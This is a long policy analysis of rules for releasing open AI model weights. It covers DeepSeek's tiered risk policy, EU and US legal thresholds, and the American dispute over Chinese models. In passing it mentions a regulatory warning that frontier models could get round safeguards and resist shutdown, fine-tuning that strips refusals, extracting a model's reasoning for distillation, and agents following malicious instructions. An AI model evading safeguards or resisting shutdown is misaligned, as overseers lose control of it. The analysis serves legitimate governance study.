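The approving body is an AI ethics committee with at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). All the members therefore appear to work for DeepSeek, and several come from teams that would want the model released, though the committee can invite outside experts. Approval by a group that includes safety staff and lawyers is a better check than approval by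 one executive, as at Meta, provided that management can't overrule the group. The published accounts don't explain whether it can.

### Separate decisions on hosting and downloading

DeepSeek assesses hosting a model separately from releasing its weights for download. Permission to offer a model through its website or API therefore does not extend to the weights, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out.

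People who download a model's weights don't get the filters on DeepSeek's service, so DeepSeek tests models with those filters off. 刘 and 赵 report that it will run this test on every model it plans to publish. 程 and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* instead list the test among the conditions for L2. Both could be accurate if DeepSeek has a general rule and repeats it at L2. If the test applied only from L2 upwards, DeepSeek could publish an L1 model after testing it only with the filters on.

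Switching off the filters also leaves the model's trained refusals in place. OpenAI, Meta and Tse's group all call for adversarial fine-tuning before a developer publishes weights, but none of the reports on DeepSeek's policy mentions it. Without it, DeepSeek could put a model in the wrong level. For example, if a model could answer 70% of a set of dangerous questions but refuses some and answers only 55%, DeepSeek might compare the 55% with its reference models and choose L1. Anyone who removed the refusals would then have a model that answers 70%.

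DeepSeek could still sell access to a model if it kept the weights private. Inc. Russia points out that businesses might then depend more on DeepSeek's cloud service, while those that must keep confidential data on their own machines could turn to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot. DeepSeek also promises to protect its weights against theft, since a thief could publish them online.

### An example with cyber scores

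Suppose a hacking test is marked out of 100. The best open-weight model scores 60 and the best closed model scores 80. DeepSeek has three new models, which have no dangerous skills outside hacking:

- **Model A scores 55.** It is below the best open model, so it is L1. DeepSeek can publish the weights once the model passes the applicable assessments.
- **Model B scores 65.** It is between the two reference models, so it is L2. DeepSeek needs a red-line analysis, the other L2 measures and the committee's approval.
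- **Model C scores 82.** It is above the best closed model, so it is L3. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if it finds a margin of safety, though it might still offer the model through its filtered service.

The committee approves Model B and DeepSeek publishes it, which raises the best open score from 60 to 65. A month later, DeepSeek finishes Model D, which scores 64. D would have been L2 before B's release, but it is now L1, so DeepSeek can publish it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, even though D's hacking ability is the same in either case.

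The case for treating D more leniently is reasonable, but it depends on B having been safe to publish. Attackers can already download B, which is slightly better, so withholding D would give little protection. If the committee made a mistake with B, the policy makes it easier to repeat the mistake with D.

### How small releases add up

An L1 model can't raise the best open score, because by definition it is below it. The score rises when a company publishes a model at L2 or L3, and it can keep rising through small steps. Suppose that each new open model is five points better than the last, and that the best closed model also gains five points between releases:

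| Release | Best open score before | New open model | Best closed score | Level of new model | Level of Model C (82) before the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 65 | 80 | L2 | L3 |
| 2 | 65 | 70 | 85 | L2 | L2 |
| 3 | 70 | 75 | 90 | L2 | L2 |
| 4 | 75 | 80 | 95 | L2 | L2 |
| 5 | 80 | 85 | 100 | L2 | L2 |

No release adds more than five points, but together they take the best open model from 60 to 85. Model C falls from L3 to L2 by the second release because closed models have improved, and to L1 after the fifth because open models have overtaken it. Its level falls even though DeepSeek has not changed C or learned anything new about it. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing open models would become more permissive in the same way if it were OpenAI's only criterion.

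The upper limit of DeepSeek's L1 would rise to 85 even if Moonshot and Alibaba published all five of these models and DeepSeek's committee approved nothing. Several companies using the same rule could each treat the others' latest releases as a new baseline.

Equal gains on a test may also add very different amounts of danger. Going from 60 to 65 might mean solving a few more textbook puzzles, while going from 75 to 80 might let a model finish an attack it could previously only start. A comparison with the last release can't distinguish these gains.

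### What the red-line analysis can stop

A red line can stop this upward drift because it depends on the harm a model could do, regardless of what rivals have published. Suppose DeepSeek concludes that a downloadable model would cause unacceptable harm if it scored 78 or more. The first three models in the table score lower. The fourth scores 80, so DeepSeek would have to withhold it, even though it is an L2 model and adds only five points.

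程 writes that DeepSeek must also record in its risk estimates how severe a harm would be, how likely it is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, how much the release adds by itself, and how much it adds cumulatively. For the fourth model in the table, the addition would be five points by itself and 20 points since the start. A committee that sees both figures is more likely to notice the drift. But 程 mentions no limit on the cumulative figure, so the committee could record it and approve the release anyway.

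DeepSeek doesn't require a red-line analysis at L1, which leaves a gap. If another company ignored the danger and published a model that scored 85, DeepSeek's Model C, which scores 82, would become L1 despite being above the supposed red line of 78. DeepSeek would still have to run its ordinary safety assessments, and it promises not to release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Whether that would stop C depends on whether DeepSeek considers everything an attacker could do with it, which makes it look dangerous, or only what it adds to the model already online, which makes it look almost harmless.

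DeepSeek's experts could also move the red line. After three releases without a known disaster, they might decide that 83 is a more realistic limit than 78, and the fourth model would pass. They could be right, because defences may have improved in the meantime, or they could be inferring too much from the lack of a known disaster.

### The undisclosed margin

To publish an L3 model, DeepSeek has to document a margin of safety internally. This is its strictest condition and the hardest for outsiders to check. 刘, IT之家 and 程 say the margin must be sufficient, whereas 凤凰网科技 says only that DeepSeek must have recorded one. None gives a minimum size. With a red line at 90, Model C would have a margin of eight points and a model that scored 89 would have a margin of one. DeepSeek could document that one-point margin even if test results varied by three points between runs, which would make it too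 small to show reliably that the model was below the red line.

Small differences can also decide a model's level. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored slightly below Mythos Preview, a difference that chance could explain. If Mythos Preview had been DeepSeek's closed reference model, that result would still have put GLM-5.3 in L2. A cautious tester would treat a near tie as L3. It is unclear from the accounts of the policy what DeepSeek would do.

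DeepSeek will publish some of its reasoning in the model card that accompanies each release. The company has to confirm there that it evaluated the model under the policy, list the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and give the reasons for its decision. A detailed summary would let other researchers repeat the tests and challenge the company's conclusions, but they would get the card along with the weights, too late to prevent the release.

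Even a fully disclosed margin would depend on where DeepSeek draws the red line. 中财网's *DeepSeek因网络安全风险或不再全面开源* (2026) and Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) both report that the company bases its red lines mainly on the judgement of experts in frontier safety and on an international discussion that is still developing. Expert judgement is hard to avoid when nobody can reliably calculate the probability of a catastrophe. But two competent groups of experts could put the line in quite different places, and DeepSeek chooses which experts to believe. It would help if the company named its experts and published any disagreements.

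刘 doubts that companies will reliably keep safety promises they wrote themselves when those promises conflict with their commercial interests. DeepSeek's policy gives outsiders few ways to tell whether the company keeps its promises. If DeepSeek published an L3 model, the public could see that it had claimed a margin of safety but could not check how it had worked out that margin.

### Are existing open models safe enough?

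L1 has the lightest conditions. It assumes that the strongest open-weight model in each area is an acceptable baseline. This is the most doubtful assumption in the policy, because other developers chose to publish that model, perhaps under weaker rules than DeepSeek's or none at all.

The assumption already looks questionable for hacking. GLM-5.3 can build complete browser exploits by itself. If DeepSeek counts it among its open reference models, a new DeepSeek model could be almost as good at hacking and still be L1. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do instead of how far they are behind, and considers them already able to contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks (CNAS, 2026). It also cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those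 built on American models. That tendency would matter to an attacker even if a model's skills placed it well within L1.

Özcan and colleagues object to this kind of reasoning in general. They want developers to base openness on demonstrated safety, and they reject precedent as a justification. L1 relies heavily on precedent, since a model gets easier treatment if somebody has already published a stronger one.

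In DeepSeek's defence, withholding a model weaker than one attackers can already download would achieve little, and it would deprive researchers and small companies of something useful. This argument is strongest when the new model is worse in every respect, but a model with a lower score may be much cheaper to run. In the British AI Security Institute's network tests, for example, DeepSeek's V4-Pro got less far than GLM-5.2 but cost far less to run. DeepSeek could therefore publish an L1 model that made large numbers of simple attacks affordable, and comparing only scores would not reveal this.

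### DeepSeek's earlier releases

DeepSeek previously published its models with little public evidence of safety testing. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said it was unclear whether the company had tested V3.2 for dangerous capabilities before publishing the weights. The article considered V3.2 unlikely to be dangerous but objected to the practice, because a developer that skips the tests won't know when a model has crossed a threshold. Its example was the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. People discovered only after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies still circulate although the original is no longer offered.

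DeepSeek may have done more testing than it disclosed. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* cites a *South China Morning Post* report that the company had quietly evaluated its models for frontier risks. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and could not establish when the evaluation took place or what it covered. An unpublished test can improve the developer's decision, but it doesn't help a hospital or regulator decide how to respond to a release.

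Other Chinese developers also published few safety results. Actualno cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only about 31 (3.6%) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. Many of these models were presumably small or specialised and posed little risk, so the figure may exaggerate the neglect. It is still a bad sign for L1, because a model that nobody has tested publicly could set the baseline.

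DeepSeek had begun to change its practice before it announced the policy. It commissioned Concordia AI to assess an August 2026 version of V4-Pro, and Concordia published its assessment on 25 November, eight days before the policy appeared. DeepSeek chose the assessor, which limits the assessment's independence, but a published report by a specialist is a clear improvement on an unpublished internal test.

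### The Chinese government's position

According to Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), after R1's success Chinese officials invited leading developers to high-level Communist Party meetings and urged local governments to adopt AI faster, while also promising new laws. Existing rules mainly covered online services offered to the public in China. Actualno reports that a company could treat weights posted on an international site as research and use the release to catch up with American competitors.

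Many observers expected the state to end this freedom. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that they had predicted a more closed system since R1 appeared, but open releases continued. President Xi Jinping attended the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Moonshot later published the model's weights, and Z.ai then published GLM-5.3's. If Beijing wanted to stop Chinese companies from publishing models close to the frontier, it had not yet done so.

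Official concern about the most capable models grew that year. In September the standards committee TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Actualno, this was the first version to warn that the most powerful models could get around their safeguards and resist being shut down. The warning closely matches DeepSeek's definition of loss of control, which includes a model resisting changes to its goals. Earlier versions of the framework were non-binding guidance for companies.

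Actualno calls DeepSeek's policy a direct result of this change in attitude, but none of the reports cites an instruction from the government. The order of events fits Actualno's explanation, and a prominent Chinese company would have good reason to anticipate what regulators want. DeepSeek's own explanation was that it wanted to manage the risks of publishing weights while keeping the benefits. It could also have acted to reassure foreign customers or to prepare to charge for its best model.

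### Measures at Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

Three other Chinese companies have tried to make their models less useful to attackers. Alibaba and Tencent released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking abilities, and Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data. These measures change the model itself, so they also apply to downloaded copies.

It is less clear how well these measures work. Moonshot's model still came close to Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important hacking benchmark. Any reduction in hacking skill would also have to last through fine-tuning, because users could try to restore the skill by training the model on ordinary programming data.

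If the reductions last, they could slow the upward drift in DeepSeek's levels. DeepSeek compares each area separately, so an Alibaba model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at hacking doesn't raise the best open score for hacking. But that score depends only on the strongest published model. In the earlier example, where the best open model scores 60, four companies could each hold their models' hacking scores at 50, but if a fifth then published a model that scored 75, DeepSeek could treat any model below 75 as L1.

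## Legal thresholds: the EU AI Act, US export controls and state laws

Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek set their own rules for releasing models, but the European Union, California and New York have also passed laws that put extra duties on developers of the most powerful models. Legislators had no agreed test of capability, so these laws mostly rely on the number of calculations used to train a model. The California and New York laws also take into account the developer's revenue.

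None of the three laws prohibits publishing the weights of models above a set level of capability. American export rules don't either, although for a time they nominally restricted the export of closed weights.

| Law | Training operations | Annual revenue | Open weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | No threshold | Exempt from some duties below the threshold | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
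| US diffusion rule | More than 10^26, or more than the largest published model if that is higher | No threshold | Exempt | Never enforced, removed in November 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million for the heavier duties | No exemption | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million for the heavier duties | No exemption | Takes effect in January 2027 |

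### The European exemption for open models

The AI Act puts some basic duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* explains that providers who release a model under a genuinely free licence are exempt from the first two duties. If they are based outside the EU, they also don't have to appoint a representative there. They must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

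To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and redistribute them. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that restrict commercial use. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open restricts it, so the model probably doesn't qualify, even though anyone can download the weights.

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists a separate exemption for open-source AI systems, which are finished products built on models. The exemption doesn't cover systems the Act classes as high-risk, so a company can't avoid the high-risk rules by building its product on an open model.

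### The presumption at 10^25 operations

A model loses the open-source exemption if it has "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes these models as the most advanced at a given time, or ones with an equivalent impact, a group expected to change as the technology improves and society adapts. The Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to this group. That threshold stays fixed unless the Commission changes it, so as training runs grow, a model can exceed it and still be far behind the most advanced models.

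A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. It can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. All of these duties still apply if they publish the weights.

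The duties rarely apply to people who modify a published model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model at the threshold, that is about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly what OpenAI needed to train gpt-oss-120b. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The original developer therefore has to anticipate this modification, because the person who makes it has no equivalent legal duty.

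### What the Code of Practice requires before release

A provider can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in their tests. They set the acceptable level themselves, as they do in their own frameworks.

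Several provisions matter especially for open weights. A signatory's tests must draw out as much capability as a realistic attacker could, and its safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how it plans to distribute the model.

If a signatory finds the risk unacceptable, its options include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Withdrawal and recall hardly work for open weights. The signatory must give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, but it doesn't have to wait for approval.

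The code also applies a relative criterion, under which signatories must protect a model's unreleased weights against theft unless the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. As with DeepSeek's L1 level, one company's careless release can therefore lower the precautions required of others.

Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

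### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could do little to a provider that ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal or recall. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million.

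The Commission's experts can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it without asking the developer for access. However, a recall order can't remove copies that people have already downloaded. A fine is more useful than a recall order because a company that expects one may decide not to publish the model. Fines are a weaker deterrent for foreign developers with no staff or assets in Europe.

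Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI published gpt-oss three days too late to benefit from this.

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

In the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country, because the agency worried that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly.

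The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports that the agency considered training compute a reasonable proxy for performance. According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the agency would normally refuse licences for destinations outside a short list of allies. The rule also covered some foreign models if they were trained in facilities built around American chips.

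The agency exempted open-weight models, as it generally does with published material. As a result, a company would have needed a licence to store a closed model's weights in a guarded data centre in Brazil, but it could have posted the same weights on a public website, where people in Brazil and China could download them.

Published models also raised the threshold for closed ones. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule didn't cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have needed no licence, even if better training methods had made it much more capable. The usual argument for a relative criterion applies only loosely here, because the rule compared models by training compute rather than capability.

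No company ever had to follow the rule, because Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would not enforce it. The rule was still legally in effect in May 2026, as Congress's audit office, GAO, confirmed in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce removed the rule on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) both confirm that this also removed the control on model weights.

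### Where export controls can still work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), published in the legal journal Lawfare, argues that export controls can still help "only at the right chokepoints". Two possible chokepoints are the chips that developers need for training and the period before a developer publishes a model's weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, extends the existing limits on selling chips to Chinese companies to cover data centres abroad that rent computing to them. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre or linked group of data centres that provides these companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

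That limit equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly 15,800 units each. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, according to OpenAI's model card, so 760 chips could repeat it in about 115 days. A Chinese company could therefore still train a comparable model on rented chips without anyone needing a licence under this rule. At 40% of their theoretical speed, the same chips would take a little over a year to reach 10^25 operations. The rule could slow the largest training runs, but it can't affect models people have already downloaded.

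An earlier chip rule deals with weights more directly. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider exports of H200-class chips to China case by case. The National Law Review lists nine conditions, including commitments by cloud companies not to transfer weights trained on the chips. A cloud company that posted such weights publicly would presumably be transferring them, but it is less clear whether the commitment covers a customer who trains a model on the company's chips and publishes it.

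Export controls can also apply before a model is published. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, Commerce acted because of a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Accounts differ on what happened next. MeriTalk, citing a Congressional Research Service report, says Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. The National Law Review, writing in July, says access to Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

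The letter named two models and applied no general threshold, so other developers could not tell from it whether their own models might face a similar order. A similar letter from Commerce to an American company about to publish weights would be the closest thing to a ban in current American practice. It could block the release because a public download is open to foreigners.

The legal basis for export controls on open weights would be uncertain. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it is unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt exports anything. Releasing weights is more clearly an export because the file itself leaves the country, but export rules have traditionally exempted published material. The constitution may also protect publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether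 weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections either way.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Covered developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and have additional obligations.

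Every covered developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time the model is deployed. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines deployment to include letting others copy or modify a model, so publishing weights counts as deployment.

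SB 53 makes a large developer's own capability ceiling enforceable but doesn't set one itself. The developer's safety framework has to explain how it identifies dangerous capabilities and uses its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. If the developer breaks its framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Meta's framework requires it to withhold a model rated High, so publishing one could expose Meta to a penalty. That amount is trivial to Meta, though the publicity from a lawsuit might matter. Meta could also change its framework before releasing the model, provided it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

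Under the law, a developer can ignore the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than an AI model. It can't excuse a dangerous answer because another model, such as GLM-5.3, gives the same one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it largely copies California's thresholds and duties, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

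The legislature's original version came closer to a capability criterion. It would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model, as a service or as a download, if the model created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition. Illinois has also taken up the regulation of frontier developers in SB 315.

### Does training compute track capability?

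Compute's main advantage as a threshold is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. For a language model, a common approximation is six operations per active parameter per training token.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the European threshold. Training gpt-oss-120b took about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the threshold, assuming OpenAI's chips ran at 40% of their theoretical speed. Yet gpt-oss-120b is much better, scoring about 80% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, compared with about 50% for Llama 3.1.

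The presumption therefore covers Llama 3.1, which is outdated, but not gpt-oss-120b, which came close to OpenAI's High level in biology after fine-tuning. The Commission could correct both results by accepting an argument from Meta that Llama 3.1 is an exception and by designating gpt-oss-120b because of its millions of downloads. But then someone would have to assess the models individually, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

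Total training compute is also a poor measure of improvements made late in training, like those that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. Developers generally use much less compute at that stage than to train the base model, so the total may barely increase while the model's hacking ability changes substantially.

The state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations is more likely to exclude open-weight models. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters per token, so its initial training would have needed about 400 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. That is more than 25 times as much data as Meta used for Llama 3.1. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but Muse Spark Open, the most capable American open-weight model, may well be below California's threshold. In that case, SB 53 didn't require Meta to publish a report on it.

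### Does revenue?

Revenue is an even poorer guide to what a model can do. Z.ai's revenue in 2024 was about 312 million yuan (roughly $43 million), according to its share prospectus. That would have had to grow more than tenfold in 2025 for Z.ai to count as a large developer when it published GLM-5.3 in August 2026. GLM-5.3 is one of the most capable hacking models that anyone can download, but Z.ai would probably escape the heavier duties in California's law even if the state could enforce it against a company in Beijing.

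The test can also apply to the wrong companies, because it counts all revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. If a supermarket chain with $1 billion in sales trained a very large model to plan deliveries, it might have to write a catastrophic-risk framework even though the model had no dangerous capabilities.

Legislators used revenue as a threshold to spare small companies the cost of compliance, which is a reasonable aim. This works fairly well for hosted models, because a small company usually has few customers and can cut off their access, but it works badly for open weights. A company with almost no revenue can publish a model that millions of people download, and the wealthy cloud companies that then host it have no developer duties under SB 53, because they didn't train it.

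## The American dispute over who should set the criterion

Until 2026, the American government left the decision to publish weights almost entirely to developers. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor them and prepare to act if the risks grew. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and treated the decision to release one as the developer's own. Neither document named a level of capability at which the government should intervene.

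### Plans to discourage Chinese models

US officials became less relaxed about Chinese models after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays a 20 July Axios report that officials wanted American companies to use fewer Chinese models, without necessarily banning them. The options included procurement rules, cybersecurity warnings and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign companies that Americans need a licence to supply. The department had considered adding several Chinese AI labs to the list the year before.

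The article's claim that a listing would effectively block American access to a lab's technology seems too strong. Z.ai is already on the list, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) noted in a joint report with the House's China committee, yet Hugging Face could still download and run GLM-5.2.

These measures depend on a model's origin, so they would discourage a harmless Chinese translation model but not a dangerous American model. Just Security observed that the administration did not object to open models as long as American companies supplied them.

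### Distillation and the accusation against Kimi K3

Officials also objected to how Moonshot had allegedly built Kimi K3. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable model, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*.

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to answer the same way. The new model acquires much of the stronger model's skill with far less computing. Answers that include the stronger model's reasoning are especially useful because they show how to reach a result.

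Developers routinely distil their own models, but Chinese companies are accused of distilling other companies' closed models without permission. The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where requests come from. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused several developers, including Z.ai and Moonshot, of this in September, and that OpenAI linked part of a similar effort to people associated with Moonshot.

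Moonshot denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture. Both accounts could be partly true. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that distillation mainly helps with post-training, the later stage of refining a model for particular tasks, and a better architecture would help with the earlier stage too. Moonshot also had little time to distill Fable shortly before Kimi K3's launch. Anthropic had switched Fable off for everyone on 12 June, and Commerce reportedly lifted its restrictions on 30 June, 16 days before the launch. Moonshot could have collected Fable's answers before the shutdown, but the public accusations don't establish how much of Kimi K3's ability came from them.

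Anthropic has since made distillation harder, partly with a function that stops users from altering a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

Distillation affects relative criteria. If rivals can distil a closed model and publish the result within months, they raise the open-weight baseline for judging the next release. Distillation doesn't determine whether a model is safe to publish, since a distilled model can be harmless and a model trained without distillation can be dangerous.

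### Who signed the letter of 24 July, and when

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared on 24 July. Its signatories asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted narrower legal remedies for unlawful copying. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that the companies had rejected the charge that Kimi relied on stolen material, but the letter doesn't mention Kimi or any other model.

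Twenty-five organisations signed the first version, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has well over 200 names, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but still not Anthropic. It carries the original date, which probably explains some of the confusion in the press. The Indian Express, for example, gave the total as "over two dozen" while naming OpenAI and SpaceX among the signatories. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* dates OpenAI's and Google's signatures to Saturday 25 July, which fits the report in Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) that they joined over the weekend.

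OpenAI's signature was a surprise because three days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had put the company on the other side. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reported a claim that OpenAI was still lobbying against open weights after it signed. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on capability criteria for OpenAI's own open-weight releases. A company can consistently accept a private limit and oppose a public one, but the agreement shows that the letter's supporters don't all want every model published.

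### Competition and customer control

The least controversial part of the letter is its economic argument that open models increase competition and give customers more control. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Airbnb told the House investigators that closed models gave it "limited flexibility". Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

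OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, sent 60% of its American token traffic to open-weight models in August 2026, most of them Chinese. The House report warns that such figures could greatly understate the use of open-weight models, because companies that run a downloaded model themselves don't appear in OpenRouter's records. The figures could also overstate it, since OpenRouter's customers are probably the ones most interested in comparing prices.

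Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts most of this. In a 27 July statement published by the company, he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The economic benefits therefore don't settle whether a developer should publish a model that can build exploits, unless people are willing to trade some danger for lower prices.

### Whether openness helps defenders more

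The letter's signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. They also expect many outside researchers to find flaws that one company would miss. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July attack supports the first point.

Amodei replied that broad access could just as easily favour attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while a defence would take years at best. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* answers that an attacker also needs practical experience, a laboratory, materials and equipment, and must get past the companies that screen DNA orders. It adds that closed models can supply much of the same text.

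The Wilson Center's list is a good reason not to equate a high score on a biology test with a finished weapon. It is a weaker reason to stop testing, because a model might replace practical experience, one of the items on the list. The comparison with closed models also ignores the account bans and monitoring available to closed developers. The two sides are partly discussing different subjects. The letter's example of a defence comes from cybersecurity, where a defender can fix a flaw in hours, while Amodei worries mainly about biology, where nobody can respond that quickly.

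There is now some evidence of real attacks. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This evidence is more serious than a score on a simulated network, but it doesn't show how much the model contributed or whether the attacker could have succeeded with a different model.

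### Concentrated power and dependence on China

The signatories also consider it dangerous for a few companies to control all advanced AI, because each company then becomes a single point of failure. Stanford HAI, a university institute, makes a similar argument about firms that keep frontier capability behind an interface, though it doesn't think open weights are enough. James Landay of the institute says the weights let people run a model, but they also need the data and code to trust and improve it.

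Open weights protect a customer from losing the model it already has, but they protect it much less from being left behind, since it still depends on a wealthy developer to train and publish the next one. Amodei fears more that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful model and use it for war or repression. He points out that such a government could keep the model secret, in which case rules about open weights would make no difference.

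The House chairmen fear dependence on China in particular. They compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is imperfect because China can't switch off a model that an American company has already downloaded, although Chinese developers can stop publishing new ones or change the licence. But a renamed model inside another company's product is harder to find than a radio on a mast.

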